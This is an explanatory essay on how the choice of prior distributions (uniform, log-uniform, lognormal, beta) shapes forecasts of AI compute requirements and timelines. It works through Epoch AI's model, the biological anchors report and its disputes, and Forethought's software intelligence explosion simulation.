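# Choosing prior distributions for forecasts of AI compute and progress, and testing how much the choice matters

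## What a prior does in a forecast of AI progress

Forecasts of AI progress estimate when AI systems will reach a given level of ability, such as doing the work of a human researcher. Many of them start from quantities that nobody has measured, such as the amount of computation needed to train a system that good, which is unknown because nobody has trained one yet. Forecasters represent such a quantity with a probability distribution, which spreads probability over the values it might take. The prior is the distribution a forecaster holds before using the available data.

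Computation here mostly means training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication. The totals are huge and vary widely, so people count in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. For example, 10^27 FLOP is two orders of magnitude more than 10^25 FLOP.

### One forecast, taken apart

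In 2023 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI development, published an interactive model of when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI whose wide deployment would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The model uses Monte Carlo simulation, which means it is run many times with inputs drawn at random from their distributions. Each run draws a value for the compute that transformative AI requires, then projects how much compute developers could buy and how much algorithmic progress would increase its effectiveness. The forecast probability for a given year is the share of runs in which this effective compute has exceeded the requirement by then. On the default settings, the probability reached 10% in 2025 and 50% in 2029, but did not reach 90% until 2084.

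That first draw uses the prior on the compute requirement. To build this prior, Epoch AI started with a scaling law, a formula fitted to real training runs that links a model's size and training data to its prediction error. It then asked how small the error must become before a human judge could no longer tell the model's scientific writing from an expert's. The answer depends on two numbers for which there was little evidence, so Epoch AI based their distributions on an internal poll. The first is the length of text over which the imitation must hold up, for which the poll gave an 80% interval of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens (word fragments). The second is how many times more text a human judge needs than a perfect judge would. The poll suggested a median of 53, with 70% of the probability between about 10 and 290. Epoch AI called this factor "perhaps the most subjective of all the parameters".

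Epoch AI then adjusted the result with a Bayesian update, because training runs of around 10^25 FLOP had not produced transformative AI. The *likelihood* is how probable the observation would be under each possible value of the unknown. In the simplest version, a failed run of 10^25 FLOP has likelihood 0 if the true requirement is 10^24 FLOP and likelihood 1 if it is 10^28. The *posterior* is the prior multiplied by the likelihood at every value, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Epoch AI used the same method with a likelihood that rises gradually from 0 to 1.

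It also shrank the distribution towards 10^25 by a factor of five sevenths on a logarithmic scale, which moves a requirement of 10^32 down to 10^30. It did so because its method gives something closer to an upper bound than a best guess. That is a sensible reason to shrink the distribution, but no observation determines the factor.

### From a compute requirement to a date

Strip such a model down and one line of arithmetic remains. Call the requirement R, today's largest training run C0, and the factor by which the largest run grows each year g. After t years the largest run is C0 × g^t. Set that equal to R, take logarithms, and

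t = log(R/C0) / log(g).

For C0, Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5×10^26 FLOP, though developers may have done larger runs without publishing the figure. For g, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or 0.7 OOMs a year. For R, Epoch AI's 2023 essay *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* offers one candidate, a distribution centred near 10^32 FLOP with a standard deviation of about 3 OOMs. With R at that centre, the gap is 5.3 OOMs and the wait is 5.3/0.7, or about 7.6 years.

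Epoch AI's 90% interval for the measured growth factor runs from 4 to 6, which shortens the wait from 8.8 years at the low end to 6.8 at the high end, a range of two years. Moving R, which is unmeasured, by one standard deviation either way gives waits from 3.3 to 11.9 years. That range is more than eight years wide, even though one standard deviation either way covers only about two thirds of the probability.

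That calculation leaves out software. Developers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with fewer operations. Forecasters account for this by using *effective compute*, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, so that doubling efficiency counts as doubling compute. The 10^32 above assumes 2023 algorithms, so C0 and g should be in effective compute too. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reviews Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report, which based its compute requirement on comparisons with brains and evolution. According to the review, Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it actually grew 10.7-fold a year. At those rates, the 5.3 OOMs in the example would take 9.5 years and 5.1 years. Crediting Grok 4 with the algorithmic progress made since 2023 would shorten both times.

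Effective compute is a slightly awkward unit. It depends on a measure of capability, as the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, notes in its August 2026 update. We can't call an algorithm twice as efficient without first deciding what counts as equal performance. The paper on Epoch AI's economic model, *GATE* (2025), also notes that a single scale blurs the difference between doing a known task more efficiently and making a new task possible.

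The formula also assumes that g is constant, so a requirement 3 OOMs higher delays the forecast date by as many years as one 3 OOMs lower brings it forward. Epoch AI's interactive model instead caps spending and algorithmic gains, so when a run draws a high requirement, supply can take decades to reach it. That helps explain why the model's 90% point is 55 years after its median, while its 10% point is only four years before.

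### What each shape commits a forecaster to

A distribution family is a general shape, such as the bell curve, with its parameters not yet set. A prior's bounds are the lowest and highest values it allows. Four families matter for what follows.

A uniform distribution gives equal probability to intervals of equal width. A log-uniform distribution gives equal probability to every factor of ten between its bounds, which suits a forecaster who is unsure even of the scale. A quantity has a lognormal distribution if its logarithm follows a bell curve, and the distribution has no upper bound. The beta distribution covers values between 0 and 1, so it suits an unknown probability. Two parameters control its shape. It is flat when both are 1, has a single peak between 0 and 1 when both are above 1, and is highest near 0 and 1 when both are below 1.

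The table applies these priors to a compute requirement. The uniform and log-uniform priors run from 10^27 to 10^37 FLOP. The beta priors cover the same range on a log scale where 10^27 is 0 and 10^37 is 1. The lognormal is centred at 10^32 FLOP, with a standard deviation of 3 OOMs. The last column shows the median after a training run of 10^29 FLOP falls short, using the crude likelihood of 0 or 1.

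| Prior | Below 10^29 | 10^31 to 10^33 | Above 10^35 | Median | Median after the failed run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.000001% | 0.01% | 99% | 10^36.7 | 10^36.7 |
| Log-uniform | 20% | 20% | 20% | 10^32 | 10^33 |
| Lognormal | 16% | 26% | 16% | 10^32 | 10^32.6 |
| Beta (2, 2) | 10% | 30% | 10% | 10^32 | 10^32.3 |
| Beta (½, ½) | 30% | 13% | 30% | 10^32 | 10^34.2 |

The prior in the uniform row is a strong assumption, even though a flat distribution can seem modest. Because it is flat in FLOP between 10^27 and 10^37, it puts nine tenths of its probability above 10^36. Its median therefore depends almost entirely on the upper bound, and raising that bound to 10^40 raises the median a thousandfold. Under the log-uniform prior, the same change raises the median by only 1.5 OOMs, but that still shifts the forecast by a year or two.

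The other four rows have the same median but differ in everything else, and the same evidence changes them differently. If effective compute grows about tenfold a year, each OOM in the last column corresponds to about a year, so the medians of the two beta priors, which started equal, end up nearly two years apart after one failed run.

The lognormal puts about 10% of its probability outside the range from 10^27 to 10^37 FLOP, where the bounded priors put none. If a prior gives a value zero probability, no evidence can raise it, since zero times any likelihood is zero. The lognormal's long upper tail also makes its mean a poor summary: the mean is around 10^42 FLOP, ten orders of magnitude above the median. This is why forecasters report medians and percentiles. The choice of parameters within a family matters too. Reducing the standard deviation from 3 orders of magnitude to 2 lowers the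 probability of a requirement below 10^29 FLOP from 16% to 7%.

### Why the data leave so much to the prior

If a factory has tested 10,000 bulbs and 200 have failed, it has so much data that its choice of prior hardly affects its estimate of the failure rate. The estimate is 2.0% with a uniform prior and 2.1% with a prior centred on 50% and worth twenty earlier tests.

Forecasters of transformative AI have no such count, because the event has not happened. Their evidence is mostly that it hasn't happened yet, which is weak evidence. For example, Grok 4, at 5×10^26 FLOP, did not transform the world. Under the lognormal prior centred on 10^32, this rules out requirements below that figure, but they held less than 4% of the probability, so the median moves only from 10^32 to about 10^32.1. (Counting algorithmic progress would make the update somewhat larger.) Epoch AI's interactive forecast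 is hard to score for the same reason. It gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2025, so the outcome we saw had a 90% chance under the model.

Researchers have good records of how fast compute and spending have grown. These records help estimate C0 and g but provide almost no information about R. Even where the records relate compute to what AI can do, the forecaster still has to extend a curve past the last data point, and many curves fit the existing data equally well.

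An optional part of *GATE* shows how a prior works in a forecast. The user gives an imagined economic planner several curves, each a guess about how the share of tasks that AI can automate will rise with compute, and assigns each curve a prior probability. The curves coincide at first, but all except one later flatten out below full automation. As compute grows, the planner discards any curve that no longer matches the observed share and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 100%. Suppose three curves start at 50%, 30% and 20%, and the data rule out the third. The other two rise to 62.5% and 37.5%, which keeps the five-to-three ratio the user set. Until compute reaches the point where these two curves diverge, they fit the data equally well, so the ratio stays the same and the planner's preference between them comes entirely from the prior.

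Forecasters could in principle use past forecasts to constrain their priors, but few have resolved. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Testing a model on older data often doesn't solve the problem either. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) presents a small model of how AI might automate AI research. Its author wanted to check the model against the years before 2026, but judged this probably infeasible because there was so little automation before 2025.

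### Three kinds of unknown

The compute requirement is the most familiar unknown that forecasters put a prior on. In *GATE* it is the effective compute needed to automate essentially every task in the economy, and the paper describes such requirements as highly uncertain. The AI Futures Project estimates the effective compute needed for an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It uses three methods, based on the length of coding tasks that models can complete, how much AI speeds up engineers, and AI company revenue. Each author then chooses weights for the three. The resulting dates were close together, which the group finds somewhat encouraging, though it grants that its members may have unconsciously leaned towards parameter values that suited their existing views.

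A forecaster can also put the prior on a chance of success per trial. Each year of research, or each fixed amount of added research effort, then counts as one attempt at artificial general intelligence (AGI), with the same unknown probability of success every time. The classical treatment, Laplace's rule, starts with a uniform prior on that probability and lowers the estimate after each failure. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (published by Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy), Tom Davidson found severe problems with applying the rule directly and widened the uniform prior to the beta family. The report uses only the inputs to AI research and the fact that nobody had built AGI by the end of 2020. Davidson offers the result as a prior for others to update on further evidence, so the same distribution can be a posterior on the record up to 2020 and a prior for everything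 learned since.

The last unknown is the shape of a trend. Two forecasters can agree on every past measurement and still disagree about whether growth will continue at a steady rate, speed up or level off. METR gives an example from the AI Futures Project's earlier model, which extrapolated the length of task that AI can complete. One parameter controls whether each doubling of that length is easier than the one before, and changing it could move the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's simpler model drops that parameter and has eight others, with triangular priors (a lowest value, a highest and a peak between them) over ranges that its author calls "basically educated guesses". It also assumes that automation follows an S-curve, approaching 100% but never reaching it, which amounts to a prior that puts all its probability on one shape.

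## Log-uniform priors over compute and software progress

Forecasters have used log-uniform priors for the compute that AGI requires, and for how far and how fast AI could improve its own software. The prior is easy to use because the forecaster only has to choose two bounds, which determine every probability.

### Deriving the distribution

Let X be the unknown quantity, A its lowest allowed value and B its highest. If every factor of ten is equally likely, the logarithm of X is uniform between ln A and ln B. The chance that X falls between a and b is therefore the distance from ln a to ln b, as a share of the distance from ln A to ln B:

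P(a < X < b) = ln(b/a) / ln(B/A).

Any base of logarithm gives the same answer, because the base cancels. To get the density, set a = A. The chance that X lies below some value x is then ln(x/A)/ln(B/A), and the slope of that curve at x is

f(x) = 1 / (x ln(B/A)).

If X has a log-uniform prior between A and B, its density is proportional to 1/x. Each factor of ten covers an interval ten times as wide as the one below it, at a tenth of the density, so each has the same probability. The median is √(AB), halfway between the bounds on a log scale. The mean is (B − A)/ln(B/A), which is much closer to B on that scale when the range is wide. With bounds of 10^23 and 10^43 FLOP, the median is 10^33 FLOP and the mean is about 2×10^41 FLOP, and X has a 92% chance of falling below the mean.

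Harold Jeffreys, a geophysicist and statistician, proposed the 1/x prior for quantities of unknown scale in the 1930s. The physicist Edwin Jaynes later argued for it from symmetry. Suppose two people know nothing about the size of a quantity, and one measures it in FLOP while the other uses petaFLOP (10^15 FLOP). They have the same information, so they should both assign the same density function f to the number they will see. If one unit is c times the other, this requires f(x) = c f(cx) for every c, a condition called scale invariance. Setting x = 1 gives f(c) = f(1)/c, so f must be proportional to 1/x.

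A log-uniform prior needs both a lower bound A and an upper bound B, because the area under 1/x between zero and infinity is infinite and the curve isn't a probability distribution without them. Data can sometimes make up for a missing bound, for example when a measurement makes very large values unlikely, but a failed training run can't replace the upper bound because it removes only the values below it and leaves an infinite area above. Without an upper bound, a forecaster would have to conclude that the compute requirement almost certainly exceeds any given figure. The symmetry argument doesn't help in choosing that bound, since someone truly ignorant of the scale wouldn't have one.

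### Ignorance in which units?

A prior that is flat in one set of units is lopsided in another, even though people often call flat priors "uninformative". Suppose all we know about algorithmic efficiency is that it doubles every 3 to 12 months. A uniform prior on the doubling time gives a one in three chance that it is under 6 months. The same range can be written as one to four doublings a year, and a uniform prior on that rate gives the same event, more than two doublings a year, a two in three chance.

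The log-uniform prior gives a probability of one half whether the forecaster works in doubling times or in rates. Taking a reciprocal flips the log scale, and raising a quantity to a power rescales it, so a log-uniform quantity stays log-uniform under both. This is an advantage when a forecaster has no reason to prefer doubling times over rates.

A log-uniform prior over compute is not neutral in every respect. Someone unsure of the scale of the *exponent* could instead spread probability log-uniformly over the exponents from 23 to 43. That would put 26% of the probability below 10^27 FLOP, compared with 20% under the ordinary log-uniform prior. But this alternative depends on the unit. In petaFLOP, the exponents run from 8 to 28, and the same method puts 32% below the same amount of compute, while the ordinary log-uniform prior still gives 20%.

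Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, reaches a similar conclusion without the symmetry argument. He considers a problem whose difficulty we don't know to within an order of magnitude, and suggests as a rough test of that ignorance that no range from X to 10X should hold more than 30% of the probability. The distribution should then be fairly smooth on a log scale and not too narrow. It will probably have a single peak, unless we have distinct ideas about how someone might solve the problem.

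A log-uniform prior passes the 30% test whenever its bounds are more than about 3.3 OOMs apart. The lognormal centred on 10^32 FLOP with a standard deviation of 3 OOMs also passes, since it never puts more than 13% of its probability in any factor of ten. The test therefore supports a broad prior on a log scale, but not the log-uniform one in particular. If anything, it counts against the log-uniform prior's sharp edges at A and B, where the density drops from its full value to zero. Near the middle of the range, a broad lognormal and a log-uniform prior give similar answers.

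### A worked case

A log-uniform prior on the compute required for AGI, with bounds of 10^23 and 10^43 FLOP, spans 20 orders of magnitude (OOMs) and assigns 5% to each. If developers have reached 10^27 FLOP, about twice the largest known training run, without success, the crude likelihood of 0 or 1 eliminates the four lowest OOMs and raises each of the other sixteen to 6.25%.

If compute grows fivefold a year, developers cover 0.7 OOMs a year, so the chance of AGI arriving is 0.7 × 6.25%, or about 4.4%, in each year until compute reaches the upper bound. The wait is t = log(R/C0)/log(g), which is linear in log R when g is constant. A uniform prior on log R therefore makes the arrival date uniform too, in this case over the next 23 years, with a median of 11.4 years.

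The table compares this with a uniform prior on the same bounds, which initially had about 10^-16 of its probability below 10^27. The third column gives the chance that AGI has arrived by then, and the fourth gives the chance that it arrives in the following year if it hasn't.

| Years from now | Largest run (FLOP) | Arrived, log-uniform | Next year if not, log-uniform | Arrived, uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
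| 0 | 10^27 | 0% | 4.4% | 0% |
| 5 | 10^30.5 | 22% | 5.6% | under 0.001% |
| 10 | 10^34 | 44% | 7.8% | under 0.001% |
| 15 | 10^37.5 | 66% | 13% | under 0.001% |
| 20 | 10^41 | 87% | 35% | 1% |

The uniform prior puts 90% of its probability on the last 17 months before compute reaches the upper bound, so two decades of failed training runs before then would barely change the forecast.

The log-uniform prior has a milder version of the same problem. A forecaster who uses it and has seen only failures for 20 years would have to assign a 35% probability to success within a year. The probability rises only because the remaining distance to the upper bound of 10^43 shrinks. A forecaster who considers that bound approximate should taper the prior off towards it, which would slow the rise.

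Under a log-uniform prior on compute, the chance that AGI arrives in a given year is 6.25% multiplied by the number of OOMs that developers add that year. If compute doubled each year, the yearly chance would fall to 1.9% and the range of possible dates would stretch to 53 years. If growth changes partway, the date is no longer uniform, and AGI is more likely to arrive in the years of heavy investment. For example, if compute grew fivefold each year for five years and then doubled each year for five more, the chance of AGI arriving would be 22% in the first five years and 9% in the next five.

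### The dispute over the upper bound

The 10^43 comes from an estimate of the computation performed over the evolution of the human brain. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the risks of advanced AI, had dismissed the figure as irrelevant because human researchers use computation so differently from evolution. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy disagreed in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), because he thought people could use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did. He considered it reasonable to attack 10^43 as a median estimate, but thought the number still had some relevance because calculations of this kind can give a "soft upper bound" that the true requirement probably doesn't exceed.

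In the comments on the post, a sceptic thought nothing would have changed for a forecaster if the estimated upper bound had been 10^60 instead of 10^43. Another commenter replied that if 20 OOMs lie between the present and the upper bound, a typical OOM gets about 5% of the probability, and if 40 do, it gets about 2.5%. This commenter thought that halving the chance of success at each OOM was a large change.

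A log-uniform prior implies that if a known method would solve a problem with Y times more computation than we have, there is a 50% chance that √Y times more would be enough. The sceptic found this strange, but the defender accepted it as a starting guess. For example, if 10^43 FLOP would be enough and 10^23 wouldn't, then 10^33 has about a 50% chance of being enough.

The defender conceded that the rule fails for more extreme ranges. If 2^(2^100) FLOP were enough and 2^(2^10) weren't, the log-uniform median would be about 2^(2^99), but the defender would instead guess something like 2^(2^50). Over a range that wide, a forecaster is unsure of the exponent's order of magnitude, so a log-uniform prior on the number itself is no longer a natural choice.

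The sceptic then argued that a bound based on the compute needed for brute-force evolution doesn't tell us how to spread probability over the compute needed for other methods. Brute-force evolution is hopeless with only a few OOMs more compute than we have, so it can't justify a 20% chance of AGI over the next four OOMs. Large neural networks might succeed in that range, but on this view nothing ties the compute they need to the compute evolution needs, and their performance could level off and never reach AGI at any size.

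The defender replied that the claim had never been about methods derived from evolution. The defender thought a log-uniform distribution was a reasonable first guess for any number known only to lie between A and B, including the mass of a random object in the universe, and that "20% for next 4 orders of magnitude" was a fine estimate from this consideration alone. The defender added that nobody should stop at this estimate, but that even this crude figure seemed better than most communities' estimates.

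The defender also argued from computer science that knowing a very slow algorithm for a problem is often an important sign that the problem is solvable. Reductions as large as from 10^40 to 10^30 operations seem routine for things like graph problems, and the running time of one algorithm is often a useful guide to that of a very different one. The defender had much less data for machine learning, but thought the same seemed to hold there.

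The sceptic wasn't persuaded, arguing that programmers often find tenfold reductions in compute, but that a reduction by a factor of 10^10 normally requires a fundamentally different class of algorithm. The compute used by the original algorithm is then no longer informative. Knowing that evolution takes 10^43 operations would tell us no more about a method that takes 10^30 operations than knowing that evolution takes 10^70.

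The requirement R is the compute used by whichever working method needs the least, so the compute needed to rerun evolution is a valid upper bound on R even if AGI comes from something that looks nothing like evolution. This assumes that rerunning evolution would succeed and that the estimate of the compute it needs is about right. Another commenter under *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* pointed out that this amount depends on how finely the simulation would have to represent living things, which nobody knows.

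But an upper bound doesn't determine how the probability is spread below it. The flat spread comes from the claim to know nothing else, and the sceptic's 10^60 question shows how much the forecast depends on that claim. After a failure at 10^27, raising the bound from 10^43 to 10^60 cuts the chance that the next OOM is enough from 6.25% to 3%, and moves the median from 10^35 to 10^43.5. Anyone who thinks that the amount of compute evolution used shouldn't affect expectations about the next few generations of neural networks has a good reason to reject a log-uniform prior that extends up to that amount.

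The defender's own remarks suggest that a log-uniform prior isn't quite right either. The defender said in passing that an unknown number is much more likely to lie between 10^11 and 10^16 than between 10^26 and 10^31. But a log-uniform prior that covers both ranges gives them equal probability, since each spans five OOMs. The defender's comparison is sensible, and it calls for a prior that assigns less probability to each OOM towards the top of the range.

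### Priors on a software intelligence explosion

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) also uses log-uniform priors for quantities with unknown scales, to study what happens after AI takes over AI research. Better software would then do better research, which would improve the software further. Forethought, a research organisation, simulates this loop with compute held constant, so all the progress comes from software. The simulation starts with AI that can replace each human researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast.

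The simulation moves forward one doubling of software at a time. Software recently doubled every three months, on Forethought's estimate, and full automation divides that time by an initial speed-up. After each doubling, the time needed for the next one changes by a factor of

2^(p(1/r − 1)).

Here r, the return to research, is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The other parameter, p, measures how much extra researchers help when they work in parallel. If r is above 1, each doubling arrives sooner than the last, and if r is below 1, each takes longer. With p at 0.3 and r at 2.5, for example, each doubling takes about 12% less time than the one before. Software can't improve forever, so r falls by equal steps and reaches zero when software hits its limits.

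Forethought drew the inputs from these priors and ran a Monte Carlo simulation.

| Quantity | Lowest | Median | Highest | Prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 | Log-uniform |
| Returns to research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 | Log-uniform |
| Distance to the limits of software, in OOMs | 6 | 11 | 16 | Uniform |
| Effect of parallel labour, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Log-uniform |

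The paper's summary describes all of these priors as log-uniform. For the distance to the limits, this is true only if distance is measured as a factor of improvement, from 10^6 to 10^16, because a uniform prior on OOMs is a log-uniform prior on the factor. Forethought considers ten years of progress in one year plausible only if the limits are more than 10 OOMs away. The uniform prior on OOMs gives a 60% chance that they are, while a log-uniform prior on the number of OOMs would give 48%.

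Forethought reports a roughly 60% chance that progress accelerates after the initial speed-up. This chance can be calculated without simulation. Progress accelerates at the start if r is above 1, and under the log-uniform prior from 0.4 to 3.6, the probability of that is ln(3.6/1)/ln(3.6/0.4), or 58%. A uniform prior with the same bounds gives 81%, because its midpoint is 2. A lognormal prior with those bounds as its 95% interval gives about 63%.

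Acceleration in this sense can also be brief. When r starts at its median of 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the distance to the limits, which is less than 2 OOMs of improvement.

Forethought set the bounds on r by dividing and multiplying its median by three. For any median m and factor k, the chance that r is above 1 is ½ + ln(m)/(2 ln(k)), as long as 1 lies between the bounds. Forethought got the median by making a series of adjustments to a published estimate. The next table shows what the chance of acceleration would have been at each stage, with the same threefold bounds.

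| Adjustment | Median r | Chance that r is above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate from computer vision | 1.4 | 65% |
| More efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 | 97% |
| Developers also improve AI after training | 4 | 100% |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 | 100% |
| Researchers can't exploit new scales of hardware | 1.7 | 74% |
| Returns worsen as software approaches its limits | 1.2 | 58% |

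The quality of the evidence for these adjustments varies a lot. Epoch AI's estimate comes from data on how much training efficiency improved as the number of researchers grew. The doubling to 2.8 rests on small machine-learning experiments, which suggest a factor of 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. Forethought gives no calculation for the rise to 4 or the drop to 3. The drop to 1.7 reflects the difference between two measurements of efficiency in image recognition, which doubled every 9 months in Epoch AI's data and every 16 months in OpenAI's.

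The last step assumes that r falls linearly towards limits about 10 OOMs away, so the estimate of r depends partly on the estimated distance to those limits. This step alone lowers the chance of acceleration from 74% to 58%.

Forethought also had to decide which quantities to treat as independent. In the underlying economic model, r equals p divided by β, which measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. Independent log-uniform priors on p and β would have given r a distribution with more probability in the middle than a log-uniform one. Forethought instead put the prior directly on r because the best available evidence is about r. Putting the prior on the quantity that the data measure seems a sensible way to settle the question of units.

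Forethought had several estimates of the initial speed-up in software progress. Five AI researchers' answers imply about a 10-fold speed-up when they were asked for the total, and 28-fold when they were asked about each source of gains separately. Interviews about how much researchers would slow down with less compute led to an estimate of 21-fold, and a simple economic model gave 15-fold. The prior's median of 8 is lower than all of these estimates, and only 42% of its probability is above 10. Forethought says it chose to err on the conservative side, partly because weaker AI systems would already have made the easiest improvements before full automation arrived.

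The estimated distance to the limits rests on the least evidence. Forethought first compares the 10^28 FLOP it assumes for training the automated researcher with about 10^24 for a human lifetime of learning, and widens the gap of 4 OOMs to a range of 2 to 6. It then lists ways learning could be more efficient than a human's and gives a range for each. For instance, the brain gets far less data than its size would justify, and correcting this might be worth a factor of 10 to 100,000. Better-quality data might be worth a factor of 3 to 300, and a fundamentally better learning algorithm 3 to 30. Multiplying the low ends of the whole list gives 4 OOMs, and multiplying the high ends gives 14. Forethought cut the 14 to 10 because it looked extremely high and some of the gains might overlap.

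Multiplying all the low ends together, and then all the high ends, produces bounds that are reached only if everything on the list turns out badly or everything turns out well. If the gains were independent and didn't overlap, a log-uniform prior on each would give a total, including the gap to human learning, centred on 13 OOMs, with about a 95% chance of exceeding 10, compared with 60% in Forethought's prior. Overlap between the gains would lower the total, perhaps by a lot. But when many uncertain factors multiply, the distribution of their product is closer to lognormal than log-uniform, even if the prior on each factor is log-uniform.

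With these priors, the simulation gives a 57% chance that at least three years of AI progress fit into one year, and an 18% chance that at least ten years do. The chances of fitting the same amounts into four months or less are 41% and 12%. A year of progress means a year at recent rates, from software and compute together. Forethought assumes that half of recent progress came from software, so three years of progress in one year requires six years' worth of software gains.

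The one-year results are close to what the prior on the initial speed-up would give by itself. If the pace stayed constant after automation, three years of progress in one year would need a speed-up of at least 6, which has a 60% chance under the prior. Ten years of progress would need a speed-up of at least 20, which has a 17% chance. The match is partly a coincidence, because runs that accelerate offset runs that slow down. The feedback loop matters much more over four months, where the initial speed-up alone would give a 21% chance of three years of progress and no chance of ten.

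Forethought also ran a version in which AI boosts research gradually before full automation. This version starts earlier, when software is further from its limits, so Forethought used higher bounds for r (0.57 and 5.1) and for the distance to those limits (9 and 19 OOMs). The chance of ten years of progress in one year rose from 17% to 32%, while the chance of three years of progress rose only from 56% to 59%. Forethought attributes the increase to the more aggressive parameter values.

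When Tom Davidson, a co-author of the paper, shared it on a forum, a reader objected that the model was far more detailed than anyone's knowledge of its inputs. The reader asked why a better learning algorithm should give a gain of 3 to 30 times rather than 300 or 3 million, since the known laws of physics hardly constrain the answer. The reader also worried that people would mistake the formal presentation for evidence.

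Davidson replied that the model was only four lines of code and that most of the paper's length went into estimating the inputs. He largely agreed about the limits, though. He had interviewed people about possible gains beyond the brain, asked them to guess the sizes and had others review the results. He called the range for a better algorithm, which was a catch-all for everything else, especially ungrounded. He said it was fair to argue for a much wider prior on the distance, with more probability on dramatic outcomes.

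He disputed the claim that the paper contained no evidence about the size of an explosion. Returns to research (r) could already be below 1, in which case the explosion would end early. Ten orders of magnitude is also a very large gain compared with past gains in machine learning, so r might well fall below 1 along the way. He also defended the simulation because it lets other people replace his inputs with their own and see how the results change.

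Another reader added up the ranges and found that the high ends came to 14 OOMs, not the 12 that the paper then gave. The reader also doubted that this total was so extreme, since the cost of transistors had improved by about 8 OOMs between 1969 and 2005. Davidson corrected the sum and kept the upper bound for gains beyond human learning at 10 OOMs, but he reran the model with that bound at 16. The chance of three years of progress in a year hardly changed. The chance of ten years of progress in a year rose by about 10 percentage points, from around 15%, and the chance of 15 years of progress in four months rose from about zero to about 10%.

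## Building a compute distribution from several anchors

A forecaster can estimate the compute requirement in several ways and combine the answers, instead of choosing two bounds and spreading probability between them. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, did this for transformative AI (TAI) in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). She turned each of six biological comparisons, or anchors, into a distribution over the compute needed to train TAI with 2020 algorithms, then took a weighted average of the six.

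### What the six anchors measure

Three of the anchors describe a neural network that does about as much computation as a brain. Its training compute is

training FLOP = F × H × K P^α.

F is the computation the model does per second of experience. H, the horizon length, is the number of seconds of experience that make up one useful data point. P is the number of parameters, the values that change during training, and K P^α is the number of data points a network of that size needs.

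Some of these inputs come from data. Cotra estimated about 3×10^14 parameters from the ratio of computation to parameters in existing networks, which is fairly stable. The exponent α, close to 0.8, comes from experiments on how much more data larger networks need.

F depends more on judgement. Cotra centred it on 10^16 FLOP, ten times her estimate for the human brain, because human designs tend to be less efficient than natural ones. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* relays an objection from a reader, David Schneider-Joseph, that comparing dialysis machines with kidneys, or solar panels with leaves, would have given much the same efficiency gap 20 years earlier or later. He argues that such comparisons therefore contain little information about the algorithms of 2020.

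Cotra called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. A language model gets feedback on every word it predicts, but a model learning to plan a career might need years of experience to find out whether a choice was good. She considered any horizon from one second to several years plausible, and split the range "somewhat arbitrarily" into short, medium and long horizons, each covering three orders of magnitude with a log-uniform prior.

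The genome anchor keeps the long horizon but sets the number of parameters to 7.5×10^8, the number of bytes in the human genome. With so few parameters, the network needs far less data. Cotra was sceptical of this anchor, partly because mice have a genome of about the same size. If genome size determined the cost, a mouse-like model that could pick up new video games would have cost about $2 million to train, yet nobody had built one.

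The lifetime anchor starts from the 10^24 FLOP that a brain does in 10^9 seconds, or 32 years, at 10^15 FLOP per second. Cotra raised this by about 3 OOMs, again "somewhat arbitrarily", because machine learning needs much more data than people do. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had trained on about 100 human lifetimes' worth of reading. She gave the distribution a standard deviation of about 5 OOMs and a long tail towards higher values.

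For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that 10^21 animals were alive at any time, each doing about as much computation as a nematode worm, or 10^4 FLOP per second. Over the 10^16 seconds since the first neurons, that comes to 10^41 FLOP. (The 10^43 in the dispute over log-uniform bounds is a higher estimate of the same quantity.) She thought researchers could probably succeed with less computation than evolution used, but she did not lower the median. She called this "an easy fudge" to account for computation that her estimate had left out.

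| Anchor | What it takes from biology | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one brain up to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain's computation; data points of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | Brain's computation and size of genome; data points of 1 to 32 years | 3×10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain's computation; data points of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3×10^34 | 30% |
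| Long horizon | Brain's computation; data points of 12 days to 32 years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all animals' nervous systems | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than any anchor implies | No estimate | 10% |

### The weights, and the cut at the low end

The weights are entirely Cotra's judgement. She started with the evolution anchor, which requires the most compute, and gave a 90% chance that this amount or less would be enough. She then gave an 80% chance that the long-horizon anchor's amount or less would be enough, which left 10% for evolution. After assigning weights to the four anchors that require the least compute, she had 15% left for the long horizon. She described this step as dependent on "intuitive priors that may differ from person to person".

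She said she could see how someone might put the 80% closer to one third. That change alone would raise the median of the whole distribution from around 10^35 FLOP to 10^38 or higher.

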